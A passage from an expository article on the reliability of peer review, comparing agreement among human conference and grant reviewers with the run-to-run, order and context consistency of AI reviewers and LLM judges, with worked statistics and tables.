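A committee's decision rests on several reviews, but many comparisons between models and people need a figure for a single reviewer. The formula for the reliability of an average, which psychologists call the Spearman-Brown formula, also works backwards:

r₁ = r_k / (k − (k − 1) r_k)

Here r_k is the correlation between the average scores of two groups of k reviewers, and r₁ is the reliability of one reviewer. In 2021 the committees' average scores correlated at 0.586. Huang calculates that this implies a reliability of about 0.26 for one reviewer if each paper had four reviewers, the usual number, or 0.32 if it had three. In 2014 the correlation was 0.55 with at least three reviewers per paper, which implies a reliability of 0.29 for one reviewer if each paper had exactly three.

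Cortes and Lawrence arrive at a higher figure by a different method. They model the score that reviewer j gives paper i as

y_ij = f_i + b_j + ε_ij

where f is the quality on which reviewers agree, b is the reviewer's general severity or leniency, and ε is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The estimated variances are 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After removing b, about half of the remaining variance is common to all reviewers, which gives a reliability of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27) = 0.50. They consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the committees. But 0.50 is what the model predicts for two single reviews. For averages of three reviews it predicts 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75, well above what they observed. Their simulation of the conference errs in the same direction, since its committees share a little over 60 percent of their acceptances and the real ones shared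 about half, although that gap is within the statistical error.

One possible reason is that reviewers of the same paper influence one another. Huang raises this problem for a similar model of ICLR scores from 2017 to 2025, because the published scores date from after reviewers had discussed the papers. If discussion brings their scores closer together, the model wrongly attributes that agreement to the paper itself. Huang's simulated committees disagree on 20 to 25 percent of ICLR papers. When Huang tested the method on the NeurIPS 2021 experiment with four reviewers per paper, it predicted 21.9 percent disagreement, but the actual figure was 26.6 percent, so the ICLR figures may be too low as well. The ICLR data show no robust trend over the nine years, despite the common complaint that reviewing gets worse as conferences grow.

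*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and conference abstracts. The average ICC was 0.34 assuming that reliability really differs from study to study, and 0.23 assuming that all studies estimate one common value, which gives large studies much more weight. The second average is lower because larger studies tended to find less agreement. Bornmann and colleagues interpret this as publication bias, with small studies published mainly when they report high agreement. A separate group of results had an average kappa of 0.17. Nine of the 44 coefficients behind the ICC averages were correlations between reviewers, which the analysis squared. This makes agreement look lower than it was, because in the true-score model the correlation itself is the reliability. Neither the academic discipline nor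 hiding the authors' names made a significant difference to agreement.

Another measure is how often reviewers agree on which of two papers is better. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, calculated this for 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences on OpenReview, a public reviewing platform. For pairs of papers from the same conference, they checked whether the scores from each paper's first-listed reviewer ranked the two papers in the same order as the scores from reviewers at another position on the lists. They excluded ties and repeated the comparison with 1,000 random choices of position. The rankings agreed in 61.0 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

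The "first reviewer" of one paper is usually a different person from the first reviewer of the other, so most comparisons involve four people. If a severe reviewer gets the better paper, it can score lower than the other paper even though all four people would have ranked the two the same way. Bao and colleagues therefore treat 61 percent as a minimum that a reliable model should exceed, and expect two people who had each read both papers to agree more often.

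The 61 percent agreement rate is consistent with the other figures, although it looks worse. If scores are normally distributed and errors are independent, reviewers with reliability r agree on the order of two papers with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, so 61 percent agreement corresponds to a reliability of about 0.34. This estimate is approximate because real rating scales have few steps and the formula doesn't account for ties.

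### Grant applications

Grant reviewers agree about as little. In *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, all scored from 1 to 7. The table shows their results after exclusions. The average deviation is how far, in points, a reviewer's score typically is from the application's average score.

| Funder | Standard deviation of scores | Average deviation | ICC, one reviewer | ICC, average of reviewers | Reviewers needed for an ICC of 0.75 |
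|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer Society | 1.11 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 8 |
| Kavli Trust | 1.64 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 9 |
| Research Council | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 11 |
| Foundation Dam | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 14 |

Foundation Dam's reviewers differed by the fewest points but had the lowest ICC, because their scores varied so little overall. A funder that looked only at average deviation would conclude that they were the most dependable.

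Other funders have similar figures. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, analysed 23,414 ratings from the Austrian Science Fund. Hesselberg and colleagues give a single-reviewer ICC of 0.26 for these ratings. Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2017), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, list values of 0.19 to 0.23 from earlier work, along with two studies that found much more agreement. One of the two, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, covers a European fellowship programme and attributes part of the agreement to the high quality of the proposals. Reviewers may give similar scores simply because most proposals are good, so this agreement need not mean high reliability.

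The lowest agreement comes from a study of grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated the agency's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications, and found no agreement between reviewers of the same application. The NIH eventually funded all 25, some after a revision, so the experiment shows that reviewers could not rank good applications consistently, but not whether they could tell good applications from bad ones.

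*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* includes weak applications. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81 to 82 percent of the poorer ones but only 33 to 35 percent of the best. Part of this gap is due to chance, because even random decisions agree less often on the rarer verdict, so the whole gap can't be attributed to reviewers recognising bad work more easily than good work. At the NeurIPS 2021 acceptance rate, two committees deciding at random would share 77 percent of their rejections and 23 percent of their acceptances.

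### What the disagreement contains

Hesselberg and colleagues use a classification from the book *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Level noise is the tendency of some reviewers to be harsher than others on everything. Pattern noise is a reviewer's particular reaction to a particular document, such as being hard on quantitative proposals. Occasion noise is the variation in one person's judgment of the same document from one day to another.

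Level noise, the difference in severity between reviewers, seems to account for little of the variation in scores. In the NeurIPS 2014 model, severity accounts for 0.24 of a total variance of 2.79, or about 9 percent. Hesselberg and colleagues rescaled every Norwegian reviewer's scores to remove leniency and severity, and disagreement fell by only about 1.5 percent. Correcting for harsh reviewers is therefore worth doing for fairness, but most of the disagreement would remain.

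Hesselberg and colleagues found, contrary to their prediction, that specialists chosen for their knowledge of the topic disagreed about 15 percent more than general panel members. Specialists may notice more of the issues on which informed people differ, or they may receive the most complicated applications. Reviewers assigned to assess an application in depth disagreed about 6 percent less than ordinary panel members, so spending more time and effort on a review may improve agreement a little.

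Beygelzimer and colleagues showed NeurIPS area chairs the other committee's reviews of the disputed papers and received feedback on 99 of the 203. In 48 percent of responses, the chairs said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45 percent they stood by their own decision, and in 7 percent they thought the other committee was right. Some of the disputes were about how much a contribution or a limitation mattered, which two committees can judge differently without either being wrong. In others, one committee missed a serious problem that the other found, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work.

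Reviewers may also weigh the criteria differently when they combine technical quality, clarity, originality and significance into the one overall score that NeurIPS asked for. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that this causes some of the subjective variation, and they suggest that reviewers score each criterion separately and that the conference decide how to combine the scores. Reviewers could still disagree about how original a paper is. In a survey of NeurIPS 2021 authors that Beygelzimer and colleagues describe, even co-authors, who know the work intimately, disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better.

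Two committees can each be unanimous about a paper and still reach opposite decisions, as happened with 24 of the duplicated papers.

### The value of disagreement

An editor may want reviewers who disagree. If a statistician finds an error in the analysis and a clinician says the question is important, their scores will differ, but the editor learns more than from two statisticians who make the same point. Bornmann and colleagues cite researchers who defend disagreement on these grounds. Among them, Bailar regards very high agreement as a sign that some reviewers are redundant, and Langfeldt argues that low agreement can mean that a panel represents a wide range of competent opinion.

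Cortes and Lawrence add that if errors are unavoidable, it may be better for them to vary, because an unusual paper that one committee wrongly rejects then has a chance with the next. They traced 680 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found that 427 had been published elsewhere. The most cited of the rejected papers has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

Hesselberg and colleagues accept that some disagreement is useful, but only up to a limit. They compare reviewing to taking someone's temperature twice in a row. A difference of 0.3 degrees is tolerable, but nobody could rely on a thermometer whose readings differ by 3 degrees, however good the explanation. If a different set of reviewers would probably reverse a funding decision, the decision depends more on the choice of reviewers than on the application.

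The NeurIPS experiments support this reply. The case for diverse reviewers assumes that an editor or area chair can combine their opinions into a better decision. Such decisions should vary less than the individual reviews. But in the experiments, half of the acceptances still depended on which committee reviewed the paper, even after the reviewers had discussed the papers and the area chairs had weighed the arguments. In 2021 the correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 during the discussion. The Marie Curie study cites earlier research on grant panels in which discussion brought panel members closer together but did not make the final score more reliable.

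If most disputed papers really are borderline, the conference loses little by accepting one instead of another. But an arbitrary decision can matter a lot to an early-career author with only a few papers. Cortes and Lawrence warn against judging individual researchers by the number of papers they have at top conferences.

### The same reviewer twice

None of these studies asked reviewers to judge the same document again after a delay, so they measure inter-rater reliability but not test-retest reliability. In the NeurIPS 2014 model, the last term, ε, combines a reviewer's lasting opinion of a paper with the effects of that day's mood and attention, and one reading per reviewer can't separate the two. The data are therefore compatible with any test-retest reliability from about 0.3 to 1. If ε were entirely lasting opinion, reviewers would repeat their scores exactly and the figure would be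 1. If ε were entirely chance, they would agree with themselves no better than with a colleague, and the correlation between the committees implies that this agreement is about 0.3.

There is little direct evidence on how consistently a reviewer scores the same paper twice, because it is hard to collect. The reviewer is likely to recognise the paper and may remember the earlier score, which would make people look more consistent than they are. Waiting a year weakens the memory, but in that time the field moves on and the reviewer learns more. A result that once seemed original may no longer seem so, and a lower score would then be reasonable. Hiding repeated items in a large batch can work for short texts such as abstracts, but it is much harder with full papers that take hours to read.

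The other obstacle is the extra work for reviewers. Duplicating a tenth of the submissions in 2021 increased the committee's workload by about 10 percent, and the reviewers were unpaid volunteers. The second committee gave each duplicated paper another chance of acceptance, but asking the same people to repeat their reviews would take similar effort and contribute little to the decision.

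## Running the same review again

Test-retest reliability is hard to measure in people, but measuring it in an AI reviewer only requires paying for extra runs. Researchers have now rerun AI reviewers on conference papers, computer code, summaries and AI-written manuscripts. The scores often change, usually by a small amount. The studies use several measures that are not directly comparable, and how large the problem looks depends a lot on which one is used.

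### Why identical input gives different scores

The most obvious cause is sampling, the element of chance in how the software picks each token. The probabilities come from numbers called logits, one for each candidate token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. If token i has logit z_i and the temperature is τ, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

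where the sum covers every token the model could choose. Suppose a model is about to write its rating, and the logits are 0 for a 5, 2 for a 6 and 1 for a 7, with everything else negligible.

| Temperature | Chance of a 5 | Chance of a 6 | Chance of a 7 | Chance that two runs match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 86.7% | 11.7% | 77% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 66.5% | 24.5% | 51% |
| 2 | 18.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 39% |

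As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of a 6 approaches 100 percent. At exactly zero, the software skips the draw and takes the most likely token.

Most AI reviewers write some text before the rating, and each token they write becomes part of the input for the next one. A small early difference can therefore grow. If one run lists a missing baseline as the first weakness and another lists unclear notation, the two reviews may develop different complaints and end in different ratings.

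An experiment by Guo gives some idea of how much of the variation arises this way. Guo removed the scores and recommendations from finished reviews and had models rate the remaining critiques twice, without seeing the papers. Two Gemini models gave the same rating both times in 91 of 96 cases. When the same models reviewed the papers again from scratch, 8 of 48 ratings crossed the line between reject and accept. Most of the variation in these models therefore seems to arise while they read the paper and write the critique. Two Claude Opus models showed no such difference, repeating 85 of 88 ratings of fixed critiques and crossing the line in only 2 of 46 full reviews.

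Leysen and colleagues found a similar pattern in one model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which changed its rating for 6 percent of papers when it gave only a rating and for at least 10 percent when it wrote a review first.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but answers can still change because computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the last digits of a sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change how the hardware groups and orders its additions. The same paper can therefore produce slightly different logits depending on how busy the server is.

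Such tiny differences matter only when the two most likely tokens are almost tied, but a long review has many places where that can happen. If they change the chosen token once in a thousand tokens, a 600-token review has only a 55 percent chance of coming out identical on a second run. After the first changed token, the two texts can diverge as they do under sampling.

*Measuring Determinism in Large Language Models for Software Code Review* (Klishevich, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, 2025) tested four models at temperature zero. Each model reviewed 70 sets of changes to Java programs five times, with the same prompt and a cleared context each time. The assessments still varied, more for some models than for others. Batching is a plausible cause, although a provider's system can also differ in other ways between requests.

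Jev, which returns probabilities and generates no text, gave different ratings on its two runs for 5 percent of the papers. Leysen and colleagues took its most likely rating each time instead of sampling one, so the probabilities themselves must have changed between requests. Rounding or some random step inside Jev could be responsible.

### Switching the randomness off

A user who wants stable scores can set the temperature to zero or fix the seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call this "fixed randomness" in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024). The score becomes repeatable, but it is only one of the scores the model might have given. If a model would give a paper a 6 with probability 0.51 and a 7 with probability 0.49, temperature zero produces a 6 every time and hides the near-even split. A harmless change to the prompt could turn every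 6 into a 7.

Their demonstration had three models judge answers to reasoning questions 100 times each, changing only the seed. Agreement between the three models ranged from 17 to 100 percent across repetitions. The middle half of the values lay between 40 and 47 percent, so the extremes were unusual, but a researcher who ran each model once could not have known whether the result was typical.

Turning sampling off might also make a reviewer less accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested this with three open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) on SummaC, a benchmark in which a judge decides whether a summary is factually consistent with its source. They measured accuracy as the average of the success rates on consistent and inconsistent summaries.

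| Model | Average accuracy with sampling | Standard deviation between runs | Accuracy without sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 2.06 points | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 0.50 points | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 0.32 points | 79.2% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that consistency trades off against performance. Their evidence is weak, because no model's accuracy fell by more than the standard deviation across its ordinary runs. They found a clearer benefit from keeping the sampling and taking a majority vote of three runs, which raised the accuracy of all three models.

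### How often the score changes

Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had AI models review 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and ICLR 2026, ten times each under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift*, a news report on the study, that GPT-6 Sol was the most consistent model, with ten identical scores for 56.5 percent of the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each gave identical scores for just over 30 percent. Depending on the model, between 91.5 and 100 percent of papers received scores that stayed within one point across all ten runs.

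Voss thinks the last figure obscures the problem and argues that a reviewer whose score shifts by even one point between readings "has failed at the most basic task". That is too harsh, because a paper counts as inconsistent if just one of its ten scores differs, and a one-point change matters in practice only if it changes a decision or a ranking.

The reviewers that Leysen and colleagues tested changed 5 to 38 percent of their ratings, and these changes were also small. Levels on the review form are two points apart, so changing 38 percent of ratings produces an average difference of at least 0.76 points across all ratings. The largest average difference was 0.81 points, so even the least consistent reviewer nearly always moved to a neighbouring level.

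Some AI reviewers answer many narrow questions about a document instead of giving one overall score. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out follow-up research on 15 scientific papers, producing 135 manuscripts with code and logs. An automated judge then checked each manuscript against questions based on conditions set by scientists, such as whether the reported numbers match the logs. Over four runs, GPT-6 Astra as the judge gave identical grades in 86.5 percent of cases, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 57.7 percent.

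Haldar and Hockenmaier instead calculated Krippendorff's alpha over three runs, both on SummaC and on MT-Bench, the benchmark of paired chatbot conversations.

| Model | Alpha on SummaC | Alpha on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.326 | 0.265 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.628 | 0.507 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.788 | 0.563 |

Every model was less consistent on MT-Bench. On a third task, rating summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 repeated their scores fairly well for coherence and factual consistency, but not for fluency. Alpha could be low for fluency simply because most of the summaries were about equally fluent, which is the base-rate problem again. These models are well behind current ones, so the differences between tasks are more informative than the values themselves.

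Claude Haiku 4.5 was much more consistent on an easier task. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) used it to score short sentence completions from 0 (harmful) to 10 (fully aligned with human values). It gave identical scores in 94 percent of cases, with an ICC of 0.98. Its agreement with a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, was only moderate on 100 of these completions, with an alpha of 0.63.

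### Comparing results from two, four and ten runs

GPT-6 Sol's 56.5 percent and Claude Opus 5.5's 57.7 percent can't be compared directly, because GPT-6 Sol had to repeat its score ten times and Opus only four, and each additional run is another chance for a different score. To compare them, we can estimate how often two runs of the same model would differ.

Suppose each document has only two possible scores, and the more common one comes up with probability q. Then

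chance that two runs differ = 2q(1 − q)

chance that all n runs match = qⁿ + (1 − q)ⁿ

GPT-6 Sol's ten runs all matched for 56.5 percent of papers. If q were the same for every paper, q¹⁰ would be about 0.565, so q would be 0.945 and two runs would differ for about 10 percent of papers. If instead about 56 percent of papers always received the same score and the rest were equally likely to receive either score, all ten runs would still match for 56.5 percent of papers, but two runs would differ for 22 percent. Any other mixture of certain and uncertain papers would put the share on which two runs differ between 10 and 22 percent.

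| Reviewer and task | Runs | Identical in all runs | Two runs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5, conference papers, rating alone | 2 | 94% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, questions about manuscripts | 4 | 86.5% | 7–8% |
| GPT-6 Sol, conference papers | 10 | 56.5% | 10–22% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, questions about manuscripts | 4 | 57.7% | 22–24% |
| Qwen 3, MT-Bench | 3 | 61.3% | 26% |
| Least consistent setting in Leysen and colleagues' study | 2 | 62% | 38% |

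The last column is an observed figure for the studies with two runs and an estimate for the others. Qwen 3's figure would be somewhat higher if the model sometimes gave three different answers to the same item. The tasks also differ, so the table does not rank the models, but it does show how misleading the raw percentages are. Qwen 3 gave the same judgement in every run in a larger share of cases than GPT-6 Sol only because it was run three times instead of ten. Over ten runs, its judgements would be identical in only 19 to 48 percent of cases. The Auckland headline figure of 56.5 percent is compatible with a reviewer near the more consistent end of the range that Leysen and colleagues found, even though it sounds alarming.

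If two runs of a reviewer differ for 20 percent of papers, ten runs would all match for only 30 to 60 percent of all papers.

Alpha doesn't have this problem, because it compares ratings in pairs. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried up to ten runs and found that the number of runs had no significant effect on alpha. But alpha depends on how much the scores vary between documents, which the percentages in the table don't account for.

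### Standard deviations and the width of the scale

Another common measure is the standard deviation of a paper's scores across runs. If the two possible scores are one point apart, the variance is q(1 − q), exactly half the chance that two runs differ. A reviewer whose runs differ for 10 percent of papers therefore has an error variance of 0.05, or a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. If the scores were two points apart, the standard deviation would be about 0.45. On a scale from 0 to 100, even a steady reviewer might seldom repeat a score exactly, so a low rate of identical scores is less worrying.

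To calculate the ICC from the standard deviation, we also need the variance between documents. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 6 percent of its scores in Schreiber and Goldstein's test. If every change was one point, the error variance was 0.03, and an ICC of 0.98 implies a total variance of about 1.5. If the model changed its scores just as often on documents of similar quality, giving one in nine a 7 and the rest a 6, the total variance would be only 0.10 and the ICC would fall to 0.70.

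*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) reports one of the most favourable results so far. It compares AIPR, a commercial service that prompts a language model to score manuscripts from 0 to 100 without additional training, with a one-paragraph prompt on the same model, GPT-5.4. The median standard deviation of a paper's scores was 0.7 points for AIPR and 2.8 for the short prompt. The typical gap between two runs (the standard deviation times √2) was therefore about 1 point for AIPR and 4 for the short prompt. The test used only ten papers with two reruns each, but the difference between the two methods is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.014).

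Part of the improvement may come from averaging. Under AIPR's instructions, which run to about 2,200 words, the model gives separate scores for novelty, rigour, applicability, clarity and citations, and the software combines them into a weighted average. With AIPR's weights, this would roughly halve the noise if the errors in the five scores were independent. Errors within one response are probably related, which would make averaging less effective, so it can't explain the whole fourfold reduction.

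AIPR's scores also cover a narrow range, which lowers the standard deviation without necessarily making the reviewer more reliable. Dividing all the short prompt's scores by four would cut its standard deviation from 2.8 to 0.7 without making the ranking of the papers any more stable. Georgantas acknowledges and defends the narrow range, arguing that a stable score near the acceptance bar is easier to act on than a noisier score from a wider range.

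The compression doesn't seem to have made AIPR worse at telling papers apart. An accepted paper outscored a rejected one 87 percent of the time with AIPR and 80 percent of the time with the short prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. But a one-point change means more when scores are crowded together. With the cheaper GPT-5.4 mini, for which Georgantas reports more detail, 157 of 300 papers scored between 64 and 71, or about 20 papers per point. A fair test of reliability would divide each system's error variance by its total variance.

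Georgantas founded and runs AIPR, and so has a financial interest in the result. As a safeguard, Georgantas published the analysis plan before comparing any scores with the conference's decisions, and released the scores and the analysis code. The prompts remain secret, so outsiders can check the calculations but can't rebuild the system.

Rerun noise also provides a baseline for judging other effects. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had six models review ten ICLR papers ten times each to help interpret the score changes they saw after rewriting papers in a different style. Guo's check of reasoning effort shows why this baseline is necessary. Claude Opus 5.5 gave 21 of 24 papers the same rating at a lower effort setting. The setting might have caused the three changes, but a few ratings could also have changed in an ordinary rerun.

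### From changed scores to changed decisions

A changed score alters a decision only if it moves the paper across the cut-off. If a conference accepts papers that score 6 or more, a paper whose score varies between 7 and 8 is always accepted, but the decision on a paper that varies between 5 and 6 depends on the run. If each run accepts a paper with probability a, two independent runs disagree about it with probability 2a(1 − a), which is highest when the paper is equally likely to be accepted or rejected.

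Guo reran four models on the main sample of ICLR 2027 papers and counted how many papers' scores moved between a 2 (weak reject) and a 3 (weak accept).

| Model | Papers | Accepted in the first run | Crossed the line in the rerun | Accepted both times | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 18 | 1 | 17 or 18 | About 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24 | 3 | 1 | 2 or 3 | About 0.8 |
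| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 19 | 5 | 16 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 24 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −0.06 |

The last two columns are calculated from Guo's counts. Gemini 4 Hydrogen made the same decision on 21 of 24 papers, all of them rejections. It accepted two papers in the first run, then rejected both in the rerun and accepted a different one. Its kappa is slightly below zero, so its two sets of decisions agreed no better than chance. This is an extreme case of the base-rate problem, although the sample is far too small to conclude that Hydrogen's acceptances are always random.

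Many conferences accept a roughly fixed share of papers, so acceptance depends on a paper's rank. Guo also asked the models to place each paper in a percentile of all submissions. The rank correlation of these percentiles between two runs was 0.94 for Opus 4.6 and 0.87 for Opus 5.5. If scores are roughly normally distributed and a conference accepts the top quarter, a second run would replace about 17 percent of the accepted papers when Opus 4.6 is the reviewer and 25 percent when Opus 5.5 is.

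Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that ranks 150 papers by one AI review each and accepts the top 41. To measure the effect of rerunning a review, they replaced the review of one accepted paper at a time with the same reviewer's second review and checked whether the paper fell below the best rejected one. This was a control for testing whether a statement that an AI agent did much of the work causes an accepted paper to be rejected. For Jev, subtracting the effect of the statement from the total number of changed decisions suggests that rerunning alone would cause roughly 2 percent of the accepted papers to be rejected when papers are ranked by the most likely rating, and 4 percent when they are ranked by the average rating.

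These figures are low partly because Jev is one of the most consistent reviewers in the study, and partly because the simulation rescores only one paper at a time while its competitors keep their old scores. If the conference reran every review, rejected papers could also move up, and more of the accepted papers would lose their places.

When papers tie, decisions can change even if every score stays the same. Suppose 60 of the 150 papers share the top rating and the conference chooses 41 of them by lot. If a rerun reproduced every rating but the conference drew lots again, each accepted paper would keep its place with probability 41/60. About 32 percent of the accepted papers would change, even though the reviewer's test-retest reliability would be perfect. This matters in practice for AI reviewers that use only two or three levels of a scale, because the cut-off is then likely to fall within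 a large group of tied papers.

Rules that combine many small judgements can also amplify noise. Under Lee and colleagues' strict grading, a manuscript passes only if it passes every question. Suppose a manuscript should pass all 20 questions, but the judge wrongly fails it on each one 2 percent of the time. It would then pass the strict test in only 67 percent of runs. Lee and colleagues also report a more lenient standard, which requires passing only 90 percent of the questions. The same manuscript would meet that standard in 99 percent of runs. They reduce the noise by averaging four gradings of each question.

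## Changing the order of what the model reads

A rerun repeats the prompt exactly, so it can't show whether the result depends on the order of the prompt's contents. A model comparing two documents or marking a stack of essays in one conversation has to read them in some order, and that order is often arbitrary. Position bias is a tendency to favour an item because of where it appears in the input.

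### The order-swap test

To test for position bias, researchers show a model the same two documents in both orders, A then B and B then A. If the verdict depends only on the documents, the same document wins both times. If the model both times picks whichever document came first, or whichever came second, its verdict has flipped.

The flip rate is the share of pairs whose winner changes when the order of the documents is reversed. The usual measure of position bias is |P(first wins) − 0.5|, where P(first wins) is the share of verdicts, over both orders, that go to the document shown first.

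The two measures can differ a lot. Suppose a model compares 100 pairs in both orders and picks the same winner both times for 80 of them. Each of those 80 pairs gives one win to the first position and one to the second. If the first document wins both times in the other 20 pairs, the first position takes 80 + 40 = 120 of the 200 verdicts, and the bias is 0.10. If the first document wins both times in 10 pairs and the second does in the other 10, the first position takes 100 of the 200 verdicts, and the bias is zero. The flip rate is 20 percent either way. Without ties,

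flip rate = f₁ + f₂

position bias = |f₁ − f₂| / 2

where f₁ is the share of pairs in which the first position wins both times and f₂ is the share in which the second does.

A judge that always picks the first document has perfect test-retest reliability, but it reverses every verdict when the order is swapped, which gives it the highest possible flip rate (100 percent) and bias (0.5). Norman and colleagues point out that the standard set-up for testing judges on RewardBench puts the preferred response first in every pair, so this judge would get every item right. They randomised the order to avoid the problem.

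### Order effects in 21 models

Norman and colleagues ran the swap test on MT-Bench, the benchmark of paired chatbot conversations, at temperature zero. Position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. They also measured test-retest reliability for 17 of the 21 models, using Krippendorff's alpha over three to five runs per pair. Two models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had both an alpha above 0.95 and a bias above 0.10.

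| Model | Test-retest alpha, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

The published bias figures don't seem to follow the stated formula. Without ties, the bias can't exceed half the flip rate, but Qwen's bias is slightly larger than its whole flip rate. Very frequent ties could produce this. A simpler explanation is that the published figure is the difference between the shares of first-position and second-position wins, which is twice the stated measure. If so, Qwen's bias would be about 0.10 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's about 0.06. The main finding would still hold, because two of the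 most repeatable models reverse 12 to 19 percent of their verdicts when the order changes.

Qwen and MiniMax have almost the same flip rate, but probably for different reasons. Norman and colleagues report how often each run matched the majority verdict. Those rates imply that two runs in the same order would differ on about 1 percent of pairs for Qwen and 11 percent for MiniMax. If the flip rates compare single runs, order explains nearly all of Qwen's flips but less than half of MiniMax's. MiniMax's bias is low because its flips go about equally in both directions.

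The average flip rate rose from 9.9 percent on MT-Bench to 17.3 percent on JudgeBench, which has harder items. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, flipped less often on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' reasoning where they could, so these figures may not apply to models that reason at length before answering.

Even the position a model prefers can change with the task. When GPT-4o-mini compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it favoured the second in 273 of the judgements that depended on order and the first in 27. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model usually preferred the first answer, on 21 of 29 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on only 12 percent of MT-Bench pairs when their order changed, but in *BayesJudge* it favoured the second summary in 794 order-dependent judgements and the first in one. A bias measured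 on chatbot answers is therefore a poor guide to how a model will compare research papers.

### Several documents in one conversation

Most AI reviewers score documents one at a time instead of comparing pairs. Order still matters if they score many documents in the same conversation, because the earlier documents and verdicts stay in the input.

In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Grok 4.1 Fast graded 50 student reports from a graduate software engineering course in three ways: in separate sessions, in one conversation in alphabetical order, and in one conversation in reverse order. The researchers ran each condition three times and averaged the runs.

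| Grading conditions compared | ICC |
|---|---|
| Alphabetical and reverse order | 0.532 |
| Reverse order and separate sessions | 0.511 |
| Alphabetical order and separate sessions | 0.374 |

In a larger test with all 180 reports, single runs in separate sessions had an ICC of at least 0.67 with one another. If the 50 reports vary as much as the full set, averages of three such runs should reach about 0.86, so the figures in the table are lower than expected. The grades also shifted significantly when the model could see its earlier grading. The overall level of grades did not differ significantly between the two alphabetical orders, and order mainly changed which students did well.

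Zhou and colleagues also report that separate sessions were better at finding the reports that teaching assistants had given low grades, but the evidence is weak. Judging by the percentages, there were only 12 such reports. Separate sessions placed five of them in the bottom fifth, while the two conversations placed four and three.

In a larger experiment that directly controlled the earlier verdicts, *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) asked 12 models yes-or-no questions about computer code, online comments and meals. Each item appeared either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions, whose answers were mostly yes, mostly no or evenly split. Each condition was run ten times. With earlier questions present, the most common answer differed from the one in a fresh conversation in 15.3 percent of cases overall and 29.3 percent for code review. Answers shifted about twice as much on items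 where a model's answers already varied in fresh conversations as on items where it always gave the same answer. The effect was as large after 5 earlier questions as after 50.

Temkit's experiment is good evidence that earlier verdicts change a model's later ones, but its conclusion that they push models towards "no", especially when they are negative, is doubtful. For mostly negative earlier verdicts, the paper defines its bias score as the increase in the probability of "no", but the reported value is −0.113, which would mean fewer "no" answers. In a follow-up that measured token probabilities in two small models, negative and positive earlier verdicts both made "yes" more likely.

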